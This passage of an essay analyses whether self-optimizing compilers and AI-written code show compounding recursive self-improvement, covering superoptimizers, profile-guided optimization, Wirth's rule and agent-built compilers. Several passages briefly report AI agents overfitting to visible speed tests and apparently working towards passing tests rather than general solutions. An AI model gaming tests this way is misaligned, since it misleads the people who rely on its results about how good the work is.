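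No compiler can always find the fastest version of a program. For any program q, one can write a second program that takes a number d, runs q for d steps, and prints 1 if q has stopped by then and 0 if not. If q never stops, the fastest equivalent of this second program just prints 0. A compiler that always found the fastest version would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Specializers have a similar limit. Jones and colleagues cite a result by Jan Heering that no finite set of simplification rules can reduce every partly known expression to its simplest form, so in general there is no optimal specializer.

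The argument about P also gives a way to improve C. One can add a check so that the compiler returns the one-instruction loop whenever its source is P, and otherwise works as before. The new compiler does better than C on P and equally well on every other program. The same argument then produces another program that the new compiler does not fully optimize, which another check can fix, and so on without end. But each fix helps with only one useless program and makes the next fix no easier, so the gains do not compound.

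### A fixed point need not be an optimum

The generator cogen reproduces itself, and so does a compiler at copy 2, but this does not show that either is as good as it can be. By the full employment theorem, the compiler can still be improved. Even a compiler with no optimizations reaches a fixed point when it compiles its own source. The proof that cogen(mix) = cogen uses only the definition of a specializer, so it also holds for the trivial specializer, which adds a single line and saves no work.

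A fixed point is therefore where one method stops when it is repeatedly given the same input. If a self-improving program stalls, a different method may still produce large gains, as distillation did on list reversal after supercompilation had produced none. But the stalled program may not be able to produce a better version itself, even if one exists.

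## Optimizers that search under a time limit

Self-compilation can produce more than one gain if the optimizer searches for improvements until its time runs out, because a faster optimizer can then find more improvements. Yudkowsky estimates that, in this exception, a first gain of 20 percent would grow to only 25 percent, a result that follows from a short calculation.

### From 20 percent to 25 percent

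Suppose an optimizer has one hour to work on its own source, and the speed-ups it finds make the new copy 20 percent faster. The new copy can search 1.2 times as much in its own hour. Yudkowsky assumed that the gain is proportional to the amount of search, though he called this unrealistic. The second round then gives 1.2 × 20 = 24 percent, and the third gives 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 percent.

Write v for the speed of a copy, as a multiple of the original optimizer's speed. Each round follows the formula

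v(next) = 1 + 0.2v

The 1 stands for the unoptimized source, from which every round starts. That source does not contain the previous copy's speed-ups, so they do not add to the new ones. They help only by letting the search get further in the hour. The successive speeds are 1, 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and 1.2496, and they level off where v(next) equals v. Solving v = 1 + 0.2v gives 1.25, a total gain of 25 percent.

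If the first round gains *a* instead of 0.2, the speed after *n* rounds is 1 + *a* + *a*² + ... + *a*ⁿ. When *a* is below 1, each term is smaller than the one before, and the sum approaches 1/(1 − *a*). This limit is 2 for a first gain of 50 percent and 10 for a first gain of 90 percent. When *a* is 1, there is no limit, because every round adds another 1. When *a* is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and the formula 1/(1 − *a*) no longer applies because it gives a negative speed.

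The search itself also limits the gains. A copy that is 1.25 times as fast does in an hour what the original optimizer would do in 75 minutes, so a team could get the final copy's better output by skipping the self-optimization and running the original for 15 more minutes. However fast the copies become, they cannot find anything the original would not find with enough time. Even if *a* is above 1, growth has to stop once the search has tried everything it can.

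### Returns that follow a power law

Proportional returns are only one possibility. Suppose instead that

v(next) = 1.2 × v<sup>e</sup>

The exponent e is the feedback elasticity. If the current copy is 1 percent faster, the next will be about e percent faster. If v starts at 1, the first round gives 1.2, the second 1.2<sup>1 + e</sup> and the third 1.2<sup>1 + e + e²</sup>. The exponent of 1.2 is the same series as before, with e in place of a, so for e below 1 the speed approaches 1.2<sup>1/(1 − e)</sup>.

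| e | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 6.19 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.73 | no limit |

An ordinary compiler has e = 0. Its speed doesn't affect the code it emits, so it gains 20 percent only once. At e = 1, doubling a copy's speed doubles its successor's speed, so the 20 percent gain compounds every round. This is a special case of a general threshold for growing systems.

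It is hard to tell from the first three rounds which side of the threshold an optimizer is on. At e = 0.9 the speed after three rounds is 1.64, close to the 1.73 for e = 1. But with more rounds, the speed at e = 0.9 only approaches a limit of 1.2<sup>10</sup>, which an optimizer with e = 1 reaches in round ten.

### Superoptimizers and the cost of longer programs

Real optimizers that search get much less than proportional returns. A superoptimizer searches for the best sequence of machine instructions instead of applying a list of known rewrites. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the name for a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function as the original.

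Massalin's main example is a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An ordinary compiler produced nine instructions for it, and clever programmers managed with six. The superoptimizer found four, with no tests or jumps:

1. Double the number. If it was negative, this sets the carry flag, a one-bit note that the processor keeps about its last calculation.
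2. Subtract a second register from itself, and then subtract the carry. The result is −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register. This sets the carry flag unless the number was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

The last step gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero, and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

Massalin's first version checked each candidate with a full logical comparison. It tested about 40 programs a second and could reach programs three instructions long in reasonable time. The next version ran each candidate on a few chosen inputs, such as −1000, 0 and 456, and rejected it at the first wrong answer. This raised the rate to 50,000 a second, and the superoptimizer reached programs 12 instructions long in several hours.

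The faster test cannot explain most of that improvement. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that Massalin had to restrict the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. With at least ten choices at each position, testing 1,250 times as many programs extends the maximum program length by only about three instructions. The other six must have come mostly from longer runs and from Massalin's pruning method, which skips any sequence containing a part that a shorter sequence could replace.

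Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, counted the instruction sequences a search would have to cover on the x86 processors used in most PCs. They found 5,453 possible sequences of one instruction, 29 million of two and 162.1 billion of three. They cut the last figure to 3.11 billion by dropping inefficient instructions and counting sequences that differ only in register names as one. Their program could try about 500,000 sequences a second, so searching the reduced list for length three would take a little under two hours. That list was about 2,600 times as long as the one for length two. If the list grew by the same factor again, length four would take about six months on the same machine.

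A 20 percent faster copy of such an optimizer would hardly search any deeper. To search sequences one instruction longer in the same time, it would have to be 2,600 times as fast, which would take about 43 successive speed-ups of 20 percent.

### Why logarithmic returns level off

With b choices at each position, a search up to length n takes about bⁿ tests. The length a copy can cover before the deadline is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the number of tests it can run. Each doubling of speed adds the same small amount to that length, however fast the copy already is.

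Suppose every doubling of speed also adds a fixed amount k to the speed of the next copy:

v(next) = 1.2 + k × log₂(v)

With k = 0.1, the speeds are 1.2, 1.226 and 1.229, levelling off just below 1.23. Even if every doubling added 1, the speed of the original optimizer, the copies would level off at about 2.55. No value of k gives unlimited growth, because that would require each doubling to add more than the last, and a logarithm adds the same amount each time. In terms of the power law, the elasticity falls towards zero as the copies get faster, so it ends up below 1 even if it starts above.

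The assumption that each extra instruction of length adds the same benefit may be too generous. Bansal and Aiken's superoptimizer made some small, calculation-heavy loops 1.7 to 10 times as fast as GCC's versions, often by finding instructions that process several numbers at once. The gain on whole programs was 1 to 5 percent, and it was below 1 percent for programs compiled with Intel's compiler.

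In GCC, one of those whole programs, the superoptimizer made 10,326 replacements and removed 2.44 percent of the instructions. If this made GCC 2.44 percent faster, and if GCC worked under a time limit with proportional returns, all later rounds together would raise the gain only to 2.50 percent.

### Random search with a fixed budget

STOKE, the superoptimizer that Schkufza and colleagues built, is closer to the optimizer in Yudkowsky's example, because it stops when its budget runs out. It keeps one current program and repeatedly makes a random change to it, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two, instead of trying every sequence. It scores each version by how many bits of its output are wrong on a set of test inputs and how long its instructions should take, with lower scores being better. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises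 it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a program that no single change would improve. At the end it returns the best program that a theorem prover can show to be equivalent to the original.

STOKE's search was limited to 30 minutes for each of two phases, on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. Its best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a calculation used in encryption. GCC split a large multiplication into four smaller ones, but STOKE found a single hardware instruction that performed it. STOKE's version was 11 instructions long, 1.6 times as fast as GCC's, and slightly faster than experts' handwritten code.

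An early version of STOKE seldom matched the experts. It could turn unoptimized code into code about as good as GCC's, because a series of small improvements leads from one to the other. But to reach the experts' method, it would have had to build a complete new program next to the old one, with its score getting worse all the way, before deleting the old one. Random changes would eventually do this, but Schkufza and colleagues judged it too unlikely to happen in a reasonable time. They solved the problem by adding a phase that starts from random instructions and looks only for correct programs, ignoring speed. A faster computer would have helped the early version much less than this change to the search did.

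*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) also improves the search without changing the budget. It trains STOKE to propose more promising changes, aiming for the lowest possible cost within a fixed number of steps.

STOKE works only on code without loops. On a loop that doubles every number in a list, it could improve the inside of the loop but not the loop as a whole, and the code it produced was slower than GCC's. A compiler consists largely of loops and of functions that call each other, so STOKE could speed up only fragments of it.

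### A superoptimizer applied to Clang

In *Souper*, Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017) ran a superoptimizer on an entire compiler. The superoptimizer, also called Souper, is an add-on for LLVM, the compiler project to which Clang belongs. It takes small calculations from the program that LLVM is compiling and uses a solver, a program that searches for proofs, to check whether a faster calculation always gives the same answer. The solver often runs out of time, so a faster solver would find more of these replacements.

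Souper's developers used it to compile Clang, allowing it only to replace calculations with constants, which should almost never do harm. The new Clang was 4.4 percent smaller but also 2 percent slower. They could not explain the slowdown, but suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations. Earlier versions of Souper had made Clang faster. With a 2 percent loss, *a* in Yudkowsky's formula is −0.02, and repeated rounds would settle at 98 percent of the original speed.

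Even a faster Clang would not have sped up the search much. The first build with Souper took 88 minutes, against 13 without it. Souper stores every result, including its failures, and a second build that used these stored results took 14 minutes. Searching therefore took about 74 of the 88 minutes, most of it presumably in the solver, a separate program that this experiment did not optimize. For Souper to speed up its own search substantially, somebody would have to run it on the solver as well.

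Souper's store of results also weakens the effect of the time limit. Souper can quickly reuse a replacement it has already found, so a slow copy with a large store may do better than a fast copy with an empty one. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) reports that Souper adds only about 10 percent to compile time once the store is full.

Easy improvements also become scarcer. Developers have added some of Souper's discoveries to LLVM by hand, which leaves fewer for Souper to find. Sasnauskas and colleagues applied it to 15,846 small calculations from the core of Windows. With a limit of one minute each, it found more efficient versions of 935. Microsoft's compiler could already make many of these improvements, and the team added 40 of the most common new ones. Those 40 made the core of Windows about 0.1 percent smaller.

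### Rebuilding Clang with data from its own runs

Compiler developers get much larger gains from profile-guided optimization, or PGO, the use of records of a program's earlier runs. The program can be the compiler itself, and LLVM's guide *How To Build Clang and LLVM with Profile-Guided Optimizations* gives the steps:

1. Build Clang in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to build a second Clang with added code that counts what runs.
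3. Give the second Clang typical work, such as its own test suite and the source code of Clang, and collect the counts.
4. Build a final Clang from the same source, using the counts.

The guide says that users report about 20 percent less compile time, which makes Clang 1.25 times as fast. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* reports that LLVM's Windows releases also became about 22 percent faster when the project adopted PGO. *Update Clang on Windows* (Grossman, 2025) quotes a developer who found in August 2025 that PGO had cut a run of tests from 1 hour 20 minutes to about an hour.

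Developers can combine PGO with link-time optimization, which works on all of a program's files together, and with BOLT, a tool that uses profiles to improve the finished machine code. Clang often has to wait for instructions that are not in the processor's fast memory, and LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* reports that BOLT can make it up to 15 percent faster even after PGO and link-time optimization. *BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025) reports that all three together made Clang 20 run 27 percent faster than a standard build on ARM processors. In June 2026, Osmialowski (2026) closed *Optimize flang with PGO and BOLT*, a request to extend PGO and BOLT to LLVM's Fortran compiler, Flang, and LLVM has since made the change.

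More data adds little once the profile covers the kind of work the compiler will do. Clang 19 had been trained on C++ code, and its optimized version was 4 percent slower at compiling SQLite, a database program in C. When Yakubova and Meijer added C programs to the training, Clang 19 gained another 6 percent. The same addition made almost no difference on Clang 20, whose standard training was already broader. In *Use IRPGO instead of FE PGO for Cmake Caches*, Grossman (2025) tested a better way of collecting the counts and gained about 1.5 percent.

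None of these figures comes from a second round of profiling and rebuilding the final Clang. LLVM's guide doesn't include one, and there is little reason to expect much from it. PGO makes Clang run faster but doesn't improve the code it produces, so e is again 0 in the power law. If Clang did search until a deadline, with proportional returns, the 27 percent would level off at 37 percent.

### Wirth's rule as a test of whether an improvement pays

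All these methods use time as well as save it. Niklaus Wirth's rule was to keep an optimization only if the compiler then compiles itself at least as fast, which measures both the time used and the time saved by their effect on self-compilation. If an optimization adds a fraction c to the compiler's work and cuts the running time of compiled programs by a fraction g, self-compilation takes (1 + c)(1 − g) times as long as before. The optimization meets Wirth's rule if this factor is 1 or less. One that adds 3 seconds to a 40-second compilation has to cut running times by about 7 percent to meet the rule.

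Franz also described a version with two measures, in a passage quoted in *A Forgotten Principle of Compiler Design* (Hague, 2012). Every addition had to reduce either the self-compilation time or the size of the compiled compiler. One weakness, Hague pointed out, is that a compiler is not typical of all programs. The Oberon compiler did little arithmetic with fractions, so optimizing it could fail the test and still be very useful to a physicist.

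Franz did not know whether Wirth had invented the rule, and others had similar ideas. In a 1995 discussion, Preston Briggs recalled that Vicky Markstein had suggested the same test to IBM's compiler team. Geoff Langdale (1995), in *Smallest Optimizer*, replied that, because memory was so short, the developers of the first C compiler were said to have added a feature to the language only if the compiler, rewritten to use it, became no larger.

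The rule kept Wirth's compilers very fast. A contributor to the online group comp.compilers remembered a 1992 lecture in which Wirth said that the Oberon compiler compiled itself in about 6 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a C++ compiler. According to Franz, the Oberon compilers also produced better code than the manufacturers' own compilers on several machines, though they fell behind on newer processors that benefited from more elaborate optimization. Wirth also simplified the language when something was hard to compile. Mössenböck notes that only someone who designs both the language and the compiler can do this.

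In the discussion *llvm and clang are getting slower*, an LLVM developer wrote that the project had once been very cautious about optimizations that lengthened compilation, but knew of no explicit policy on how much extra compile time better code was worth.

PGO passes Wirth's test if we count only the finished compiler, but making that compiler also takes time. LLVM's script for the whole process builds Clang four times instead of once. If each later build of the same size takes 20 percent less time, 15 of them save enough time to make up for the three extra builds. The actual number is somewhat higher because the Clang that counts its own steps runs slowly. Whether PGO is worthwhile therefore depends on how long people use each version. Grossman was unsure about using it for LLVM's Linux test machines, which use many different versions of the tools.

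Souper, as Sasnauskas and colleagues ran it on Clang, fails the test on time, since compilation took 14 minutes instead of 13 even with stored results, and the new Clang was slower. Souper passes on size only if we leave out its own code and its solver's. Sasnauskas and colleagues also describe a narrower mode, in which Souper looks only at values that are either true or false. If such a value is always false, LLVM can often delete a whole section of the program early and avoid compiling it. With stored results, this can make compilation faster than it is without Souper, but that comparison leaves out the time the solver took to find those results.

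## Speeding a program up and improving its design

Loop-invariant code motion, superoptimization and PGO all preserve a program's outputs. When a person redesigns a program, the new version only has to serve the same purpose. It may use a different algorithm, store its data differently or return different outputs. The main reply to premise 4 is that an AI could redesign its improver, and this reply starts from the difference between optimizing and redesigning.

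### Fixed behaviour and fixed purpose

Suppose a shop's program sorts the day's 100,000 orders by value every evening and prints the whole list, smallest first. It uses bubblesort, which goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The manager reads only the last line, to see the day's largest order.

A good optimizing compiler might make each comparison four times as fast. A programmer could do better by replacing bubblesort with mergesort, which sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones. A programmer who asked the manager what the list was for could drop the sort and go through the orders once, keeping track of the largest.

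| Version | Comparisons, at most | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblesort | 5 billion | 1 |
| Bubblesort, compiled well | 5 billion | 4 |
| Mergesort | 1.6 million | about 3,200 |
| No sorting | 99,999 | 50,000 |

The last two figures count only comparisons and ignore the printing, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

Mergesort keeps orders of equal value in their original sequence, as bubblesort does, so the printed list is identical. The safety rule would therefore allow a compiler to make this change, but hardly any compilers can recognize a bubblesort and supply a better method. Quicksort can swap two orders of equal value, which changes the printed list, so the rule forbids a compiler to use it even though the manager would never notice. Dropping the sort replaces 100,000 printed lines with one. This is acceptable only because of a fact about the manager, which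 the source code doesn't show.

A compiler is therefore limited both by what it is allowed to change and by what it can discover. A program that was allowed to change anything could still be limited by what it can discover.

A compiler's behaviour is the exact machine code it emits for each source program, and its purpose is to emit correct machine code that runs fast. Adding an optimization changes the behaviour but keeps the purpose. This is how Wirth and Ritchie could keep improving their compilers after self-compilation yielded no further gains.

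The looser rule is harder to apply, because someone has to define "better" before anyone can test whether a new version of a program serves its purpose better, whereas testing whether two versions behave alike only requires comparing their outputs. Hal Finney raised this problem in 2008 in response to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that writes a better algorithm for its own memory. The new algorithm might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly. Finney also asked whether the change would start a cycle of improvement or would only resemble a compiler speeding up its own database. Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know which of its other tasks depended on memory and how much each mattered. He conceded that an AI without that insight would have more trouble rewriting itself, and that human programmers would probably do most of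 the work.

Programmers now face Finney's problem when they give such work to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, recalls asking a model in January 2025 to keep writing "better code". The code became faster, but the model also added many useless features because nobody had told it what "better" meant. A precise measure can mislead too. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes an agent that worked for a month on a program for finding patterns in text, using a public set of speed tests. The program became very good at those tests and much less good at others. The agent made its optimizations more general only after Luu warned it about a second set of tests it could not see.

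*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) reports that language models can speed up some programs a great deal but often produce incorrect code. Its system addresses this by combining the models with ordinary compiler optimizations and another agent that writes tests. The combination made programs up to 1.25 times as fast, a modest gain compared with those in the table above.

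### Compiler gains and algorithm gains

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed a deliberately gloomy estimate of what compilers contribute. He assumed that programs run about 4 times faster with a compiler's optimizations on than with them off, and that this speedup was everything that about 36 years of research on optimization had achieved. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, so "Proebsting's law" states that advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years. This is about 4 percent a year, when hardware was improving by roughly 60 percent a year.

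Both numbers were guesses. Kevin Scott of the University of Virginia ran the experiment in 2001 and found a ratio of about 3.3 for programs that work mainly with whole numbers and about 8 for programs that do scientific calculation. Over the same 36 years, these ratios would mean a doubling every 21 and 12 years, respectively, so Proebsting's guess was reasonable.

New algorithms have sped up numerical computing far more. The second volume of the SCaLeS report, which David Keyes and others edited for the US Department of Energy in 2004, covers simulations of magnetohydrodynamics, the flow of electrically conducting fluids such as the hot gas in a fusion reactor. Better methods made these simulations about a thousand times as fast, not counting the gains from faster computers.

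Some gains are larger still, such as those in solving Poisson's equation, which describes, among other things, how heat settles in a solid block. To solve it, a program divides the block into a grid of n × n × n points and works out a value for each. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, takes about n⁷ steps on such a grid, even if the program skips most of the zeros. Multigrid solves a coarse version of the grid first and uses the result to correct finer versions, which takes about n³ steps. If we ignore constant factors, this is faster by a factor of n⁴, which for n = 64 is about 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. Programmers were using elimination on the first computers in the late 1940s, and the full multigrid method dates from the mid-1980s, so these 24 doublings took roughly as long as Proebsting allowed for two from compilers.

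No compiler could have made that change, because the safety rule forbids even small differences in a program's results. Multigrid approaches the answer in steps and stops when it is close enough, so its results can differ from those of elimination in the last decimal places. That difference doesn't matter to an engineer who knows the temperature of the block only to the nearest degree.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to compilers. The figure of 16.8 million applies to one equation on one size of grid, and the ratio is only 4,096 on a grid 8 points wide. A compiler's factor of 4 applies to most programs and requires no extra work from the programmer.

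Even a 16.8-million-fold speedup can be a one-time gain. Any method that computes a value for every grid point needs at least one step per point, and multigrid already takes only a fixed number of steps per point, so no later algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor. An AI that replaced its own algorithms might likewise become thousands or millions of times faster and then stop improving. The size of the speedup would depend on how bad its first algorithms were. One participant in a later discussion of the compiler figures expected a lot of room for improvement, because the first general AI would almost by definition rely on new algorithms, and people seldom find the best algorithm for a hard problem on the first attempt.

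### Three grades of change

Whether the gains stop depends less on their size than on what improves. We can distinguish three grades of change:

- Faster running: the system produces the same outputs sooner.
- Better output: the system does its task better.
- Better ability to find improvements: the system's improver proposes better changes or chooses better among them.

Copy 2 of the self-compiled compiler is an example of faster running without better output.

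In 2025, Alex Gaynor, a programmer at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to improve LLVM's output. As Simon Willison relates, Gaynor noticed that LLVM was missing an optimization for ceiling division, which is division that rounds up, as when 10 items need 3 boxes of 4. A tool called Alive2 confirmed that the faster version would give the same results. Claude Code then wrote the optimization, starting from only test cases. Gaynor reviewed the code carefully, and the LLVM project accepted it after Claude Code helped make the changes its reviewers wanted. LLVM now emits better machine code for some programs that round up in this way, but the change made neither LLVM nor Claude better at discovering the next missing optimization.

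The ability to find improvements can also rise while the output stays the same. For example, the superoptimizer Souper gave LLVM's developers a list of calculations that LLVM was translating badly, but LLVM's output changed only when somebody added an improvement to LLVM.

When a compiler compiles itself, producing better code also makes the compiler run faster. But neither the better code nor the added speed leads to new optimizations, because no part of an ordinary compiler proposes them.

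In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) makes a similar distinction between self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement fits a program to its task. It usually brings a large gain first, then smaller and rarer ones, and is unlikely to replace the program's algorithm with a fundamentally better one. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better". Such a system could switch to a completely different algorithm several times. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

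Yampolskiy's example of a process that stalls is a supercompiler that optimizes its own source code. It gains perhaps 20 percent on the first application, 3 percent on the second and nothing after a few more. These figures are illustrative, and such repeated gains are possible only under one of the exceptions to the compiler proof, such as using each output as the next input.

Yampolskiy's definition also requires that a truly recursive system's improvements become more substantial over time. This makes the term hard to apply, because the first few improvements seldom show whether later ones will be larger. A system may well get better at finding improvements and still level off.

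Hall argues that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can build its own equal too, but it doesn't follow that either can keep improving without limit. Copy 2 of the compiler is an extreme case, since it only ever builds its exact equal.

Hall also tried to separate speed from ability. He calculated that if computers kept improving at their past rate, the software of the first human-level AI would run a thousand times as fast as a person after ten years, and could take a college course in ten minutes. Hall found it hard not to consider such a mind more powerful than a human one, but speed alone would not extend what it could eventually learn. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

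### Tyler's and Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky treated changes that an AI makes to its own mind as special. Tim Tyler and Robin Hanson doubted that such changes were so different from what people and their tools already do.

A writer had said that programs could rewrite themselves to run faster but could not become better at rewriting themselves. Tyler asked whether this meant that they could not do it alone. Refactoring tools make it easier to improve many programs, often including the tools themselves, just as computers help people build better editors, which in turn help them build better computers. Tyler said that when refactoring tools became common among Java programmers, many found that their productivity rose dramatically and that they could make rearrangements that had been practically impossible by hand. On this view, insight into code builds up in many small pieces, which tools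 then apply automatically.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on how much of each gain goes into making further gains. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and imagined a team that would build tools for building better tools. Yudkowsky estimated that a computer gave such a team a 10 percent advantage on some problems. Hanson thought this was far too low, even for an office worker compared with one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only improvement that people could reinvest in making still better tools, which excluded office work. He noted that some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor that people can use without a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

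Suppose tools do a fraction s of the work of improving tools, and do it instantly. The work then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If s is one tenth, the speedup is only 1.11, however good the tools are, because people still do the other nine tenths at their own pace. That supports Yudkowsky's low estimate. But the speedup is 2 when s is one half, 10 when it is nine tenths and 100 when it is 99 percent. Gradual automation may therefore add little speed for a long time and a great deal near the end. Tyler's gradual accumulation would then lead to something like Yudkowsky's jump. Tyler expected a dramatic change once people were no longer part of the loop and it could run at closer to full speed.

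Hanson objected to how Yudkowsky used the word "recursive". He argued that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept, and that each one opens up more ways to improve everything else. He asked why we should "reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture". He added that such innovations could in principle raise the rate of economic growth, but that this rate had very rarely changed.

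Yudkowsky replied that history has no precedent for an AI that rewrites its own basic ways of learning. He argued that people have learned a great deal, but the basic ways their brains learn have stayed the same, so such an AI would add a new feedback loop. He compared extrapolating from history to applying a gas law to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

Tyler thought the loop was ancient. Animals with brains choose their mates, so brains have influenced the design of later brains for millions of years. Yudkowsky called this silly. Choosing a mate puts more selection pressure on particular traits, but it doesn't affect which mutations arise. Nobody chose a mate because a slight change in the visual cortex, useless in itself, would make some later mutation useful. Tyler ended up close to this view himself when he wrote that evolution had long had intelligent selection, and that intelligent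 design would be the new part.

Hanson has the better case about the word. A change to a tool, a test or an institution can also make a system better at finding improvements, and when it does, it belongs to the same grade as a change to a mind. Yudkowsky singles out the mind because every later improvement has to pass through it, so a change there should have wider effects. That is plausible, but the black hole is only an analogy, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measurements of how strong either kind of feedback was.

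### A C compiler that Claude agents wrote

Until recently, people did the design work on every serious compiler. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini reported, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, that 16 agents had written one in two weeks. Each ran Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model. An agent would pick a task, claim it by writing a small file, write and test code, merge it with the others' work and start again. The agents had no internet access. After nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, they had produced 100,000 lines of Rust code.

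The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It could compile the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It failed on some other projects. On ordinary PCs it relied on GCC to compile a small part of Linux that runs at start-up, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. It cannot compile itself, because it compiles C and is written in Rust.

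Carlini specified the goals and a few points of design, such as an internal form of the program that would suit many optimizations, and left the rest to the agents. He put most of his effort into the tests and the surrounding software. The hardest problem was compiling Linux, which is effectively one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

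One agent's job was to make the compiler itself faster, and another's was to make it emit efficient code. These are the first two grades of change. Carlini made the third by writing better tests, which made the agents more effective. The finished compiler did not make Claude a better programmer.

Carlini wrote that, even with every optimization on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with every optimization off. *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, by Gnanasekaran, reports a slightly better result on a single program. Compiled with it, the program ran 12 percent faster than with unoptimized GCC but took 2.76 times as long as with GCC at a normal level of optimization. By these numbers, GCC's optimizations sped that program up by a factor of about 3.1, not far from Proebsting's 4.

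Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the two compilers on eight standard benchmark programs. Performance fell by more than 70 percent on average with Claude's compiler. One of the eight programs is a version of GCC, and the copy built by Claude's compiler crashed consistently on an Arm processor and reached only 24 to 27 percent of its usual performance on Intel and AMD processors. Like copy 1 in the worked example of self-compilation, it is a good compiler that runs slowly because a worse compiler translated it.

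Compiler experts were impressed that agents had written the compiler at all, but less impressed by its design. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, called it a "competent textbook implementation", like one a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He found nothing novel in it. Several choices suggested to him that the agents had worked towards passing the tests instead of finding general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite. Derek Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that at least one of the compiler's optimizations had no effect, although the code for it was there.

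John Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs, tested Lattner's concern about other programs. The compiler translated many of the random programs incorrectly. Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the fault. After 11 repairs, two overnight runs, each using a different tool and about 200,000 programs, found no more faults. So the design was sound enough for another AI to fix without rebuilding it, at least for the parts of C that these tools cover. Regehr thought this could easily have gone differently. But most of the faults were mistakes that someone who hadn't read the C standard closely might make, and he concluded that the compiler "doesn't optimize" and wasn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

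An AI-written compiler can do better with an expert in charge. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Paul Biggar describes how Claude Code wrote one for Darklang, a language he has worked on since 2016. On the benchmarks it could run, the programs it compiled executed 3.89 times as many instructions as equivalent Rust programs. The figure for OCaml, a similar language with a very mature compiler, was 3.31 on the same benchmarks. Biggar has a doctorate in compiler design and frequently corrected the agents. At one point he wondered why a new optimization wasn't helping. Claude had accidentally restored an old step that cancelled it, and removing that step improved the benchmarks by about 15 percent.

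The models have also improved since then. Woolf reports that agents can now write Rust code that runs 2 to 20 times as fast as leading libraries, depending on the field, and that the optimizations got better with each major model after Claude Opus 4.5. This fits Yudkowsky's view that changes to the mind matter most, although the new models came from AI companies, not from the optimized code.

*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) provides stronger evidence for Hanson's view. It describes a system of agents that write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors. The agents start with no example kernels. The system stores every correct kernel they write, and a language model reads this archive, picks either a kernel to build on or a new design, and gives each agent one direction to try. Separate software checks the results. On 209 public problems, the kernels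 were 4.40 times as fast as the reference versions, and in November 2026 they ranked first in three categories of a public benchmark.

More than a thousand agents worked at once, and a single fix to how the system restarted let them test kernels 3.6 times as fast without a change to the model. Dumoulin found that the number of reliable measurements the system could make, not the number of agents, limited how far the search could grow.

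*Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes the developers of TVM, a compiler for machine-learning programs, on whether people will still need compilers if agents can optimize programs directly. They would keep a small, stable compiler, because without one the agents would have to reinvent the same tools for every new kernel.

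## The condition under which gains compound

A better archive of kernels or a better set of tests can make later improvements come sooner. The gains compound only if each one contributes enough to the next, and a short calculation gives the threshold.

### One bond or reinvested coupons

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, by Yudkowsky, likens the self-optimizing compiler to a single bond. In the example, a man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend urges him to try compound interest, so he buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, and he spends the coupons too. He thinks he has followed the advice, since he used some of his earnings to raise his earnings. But his income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there.

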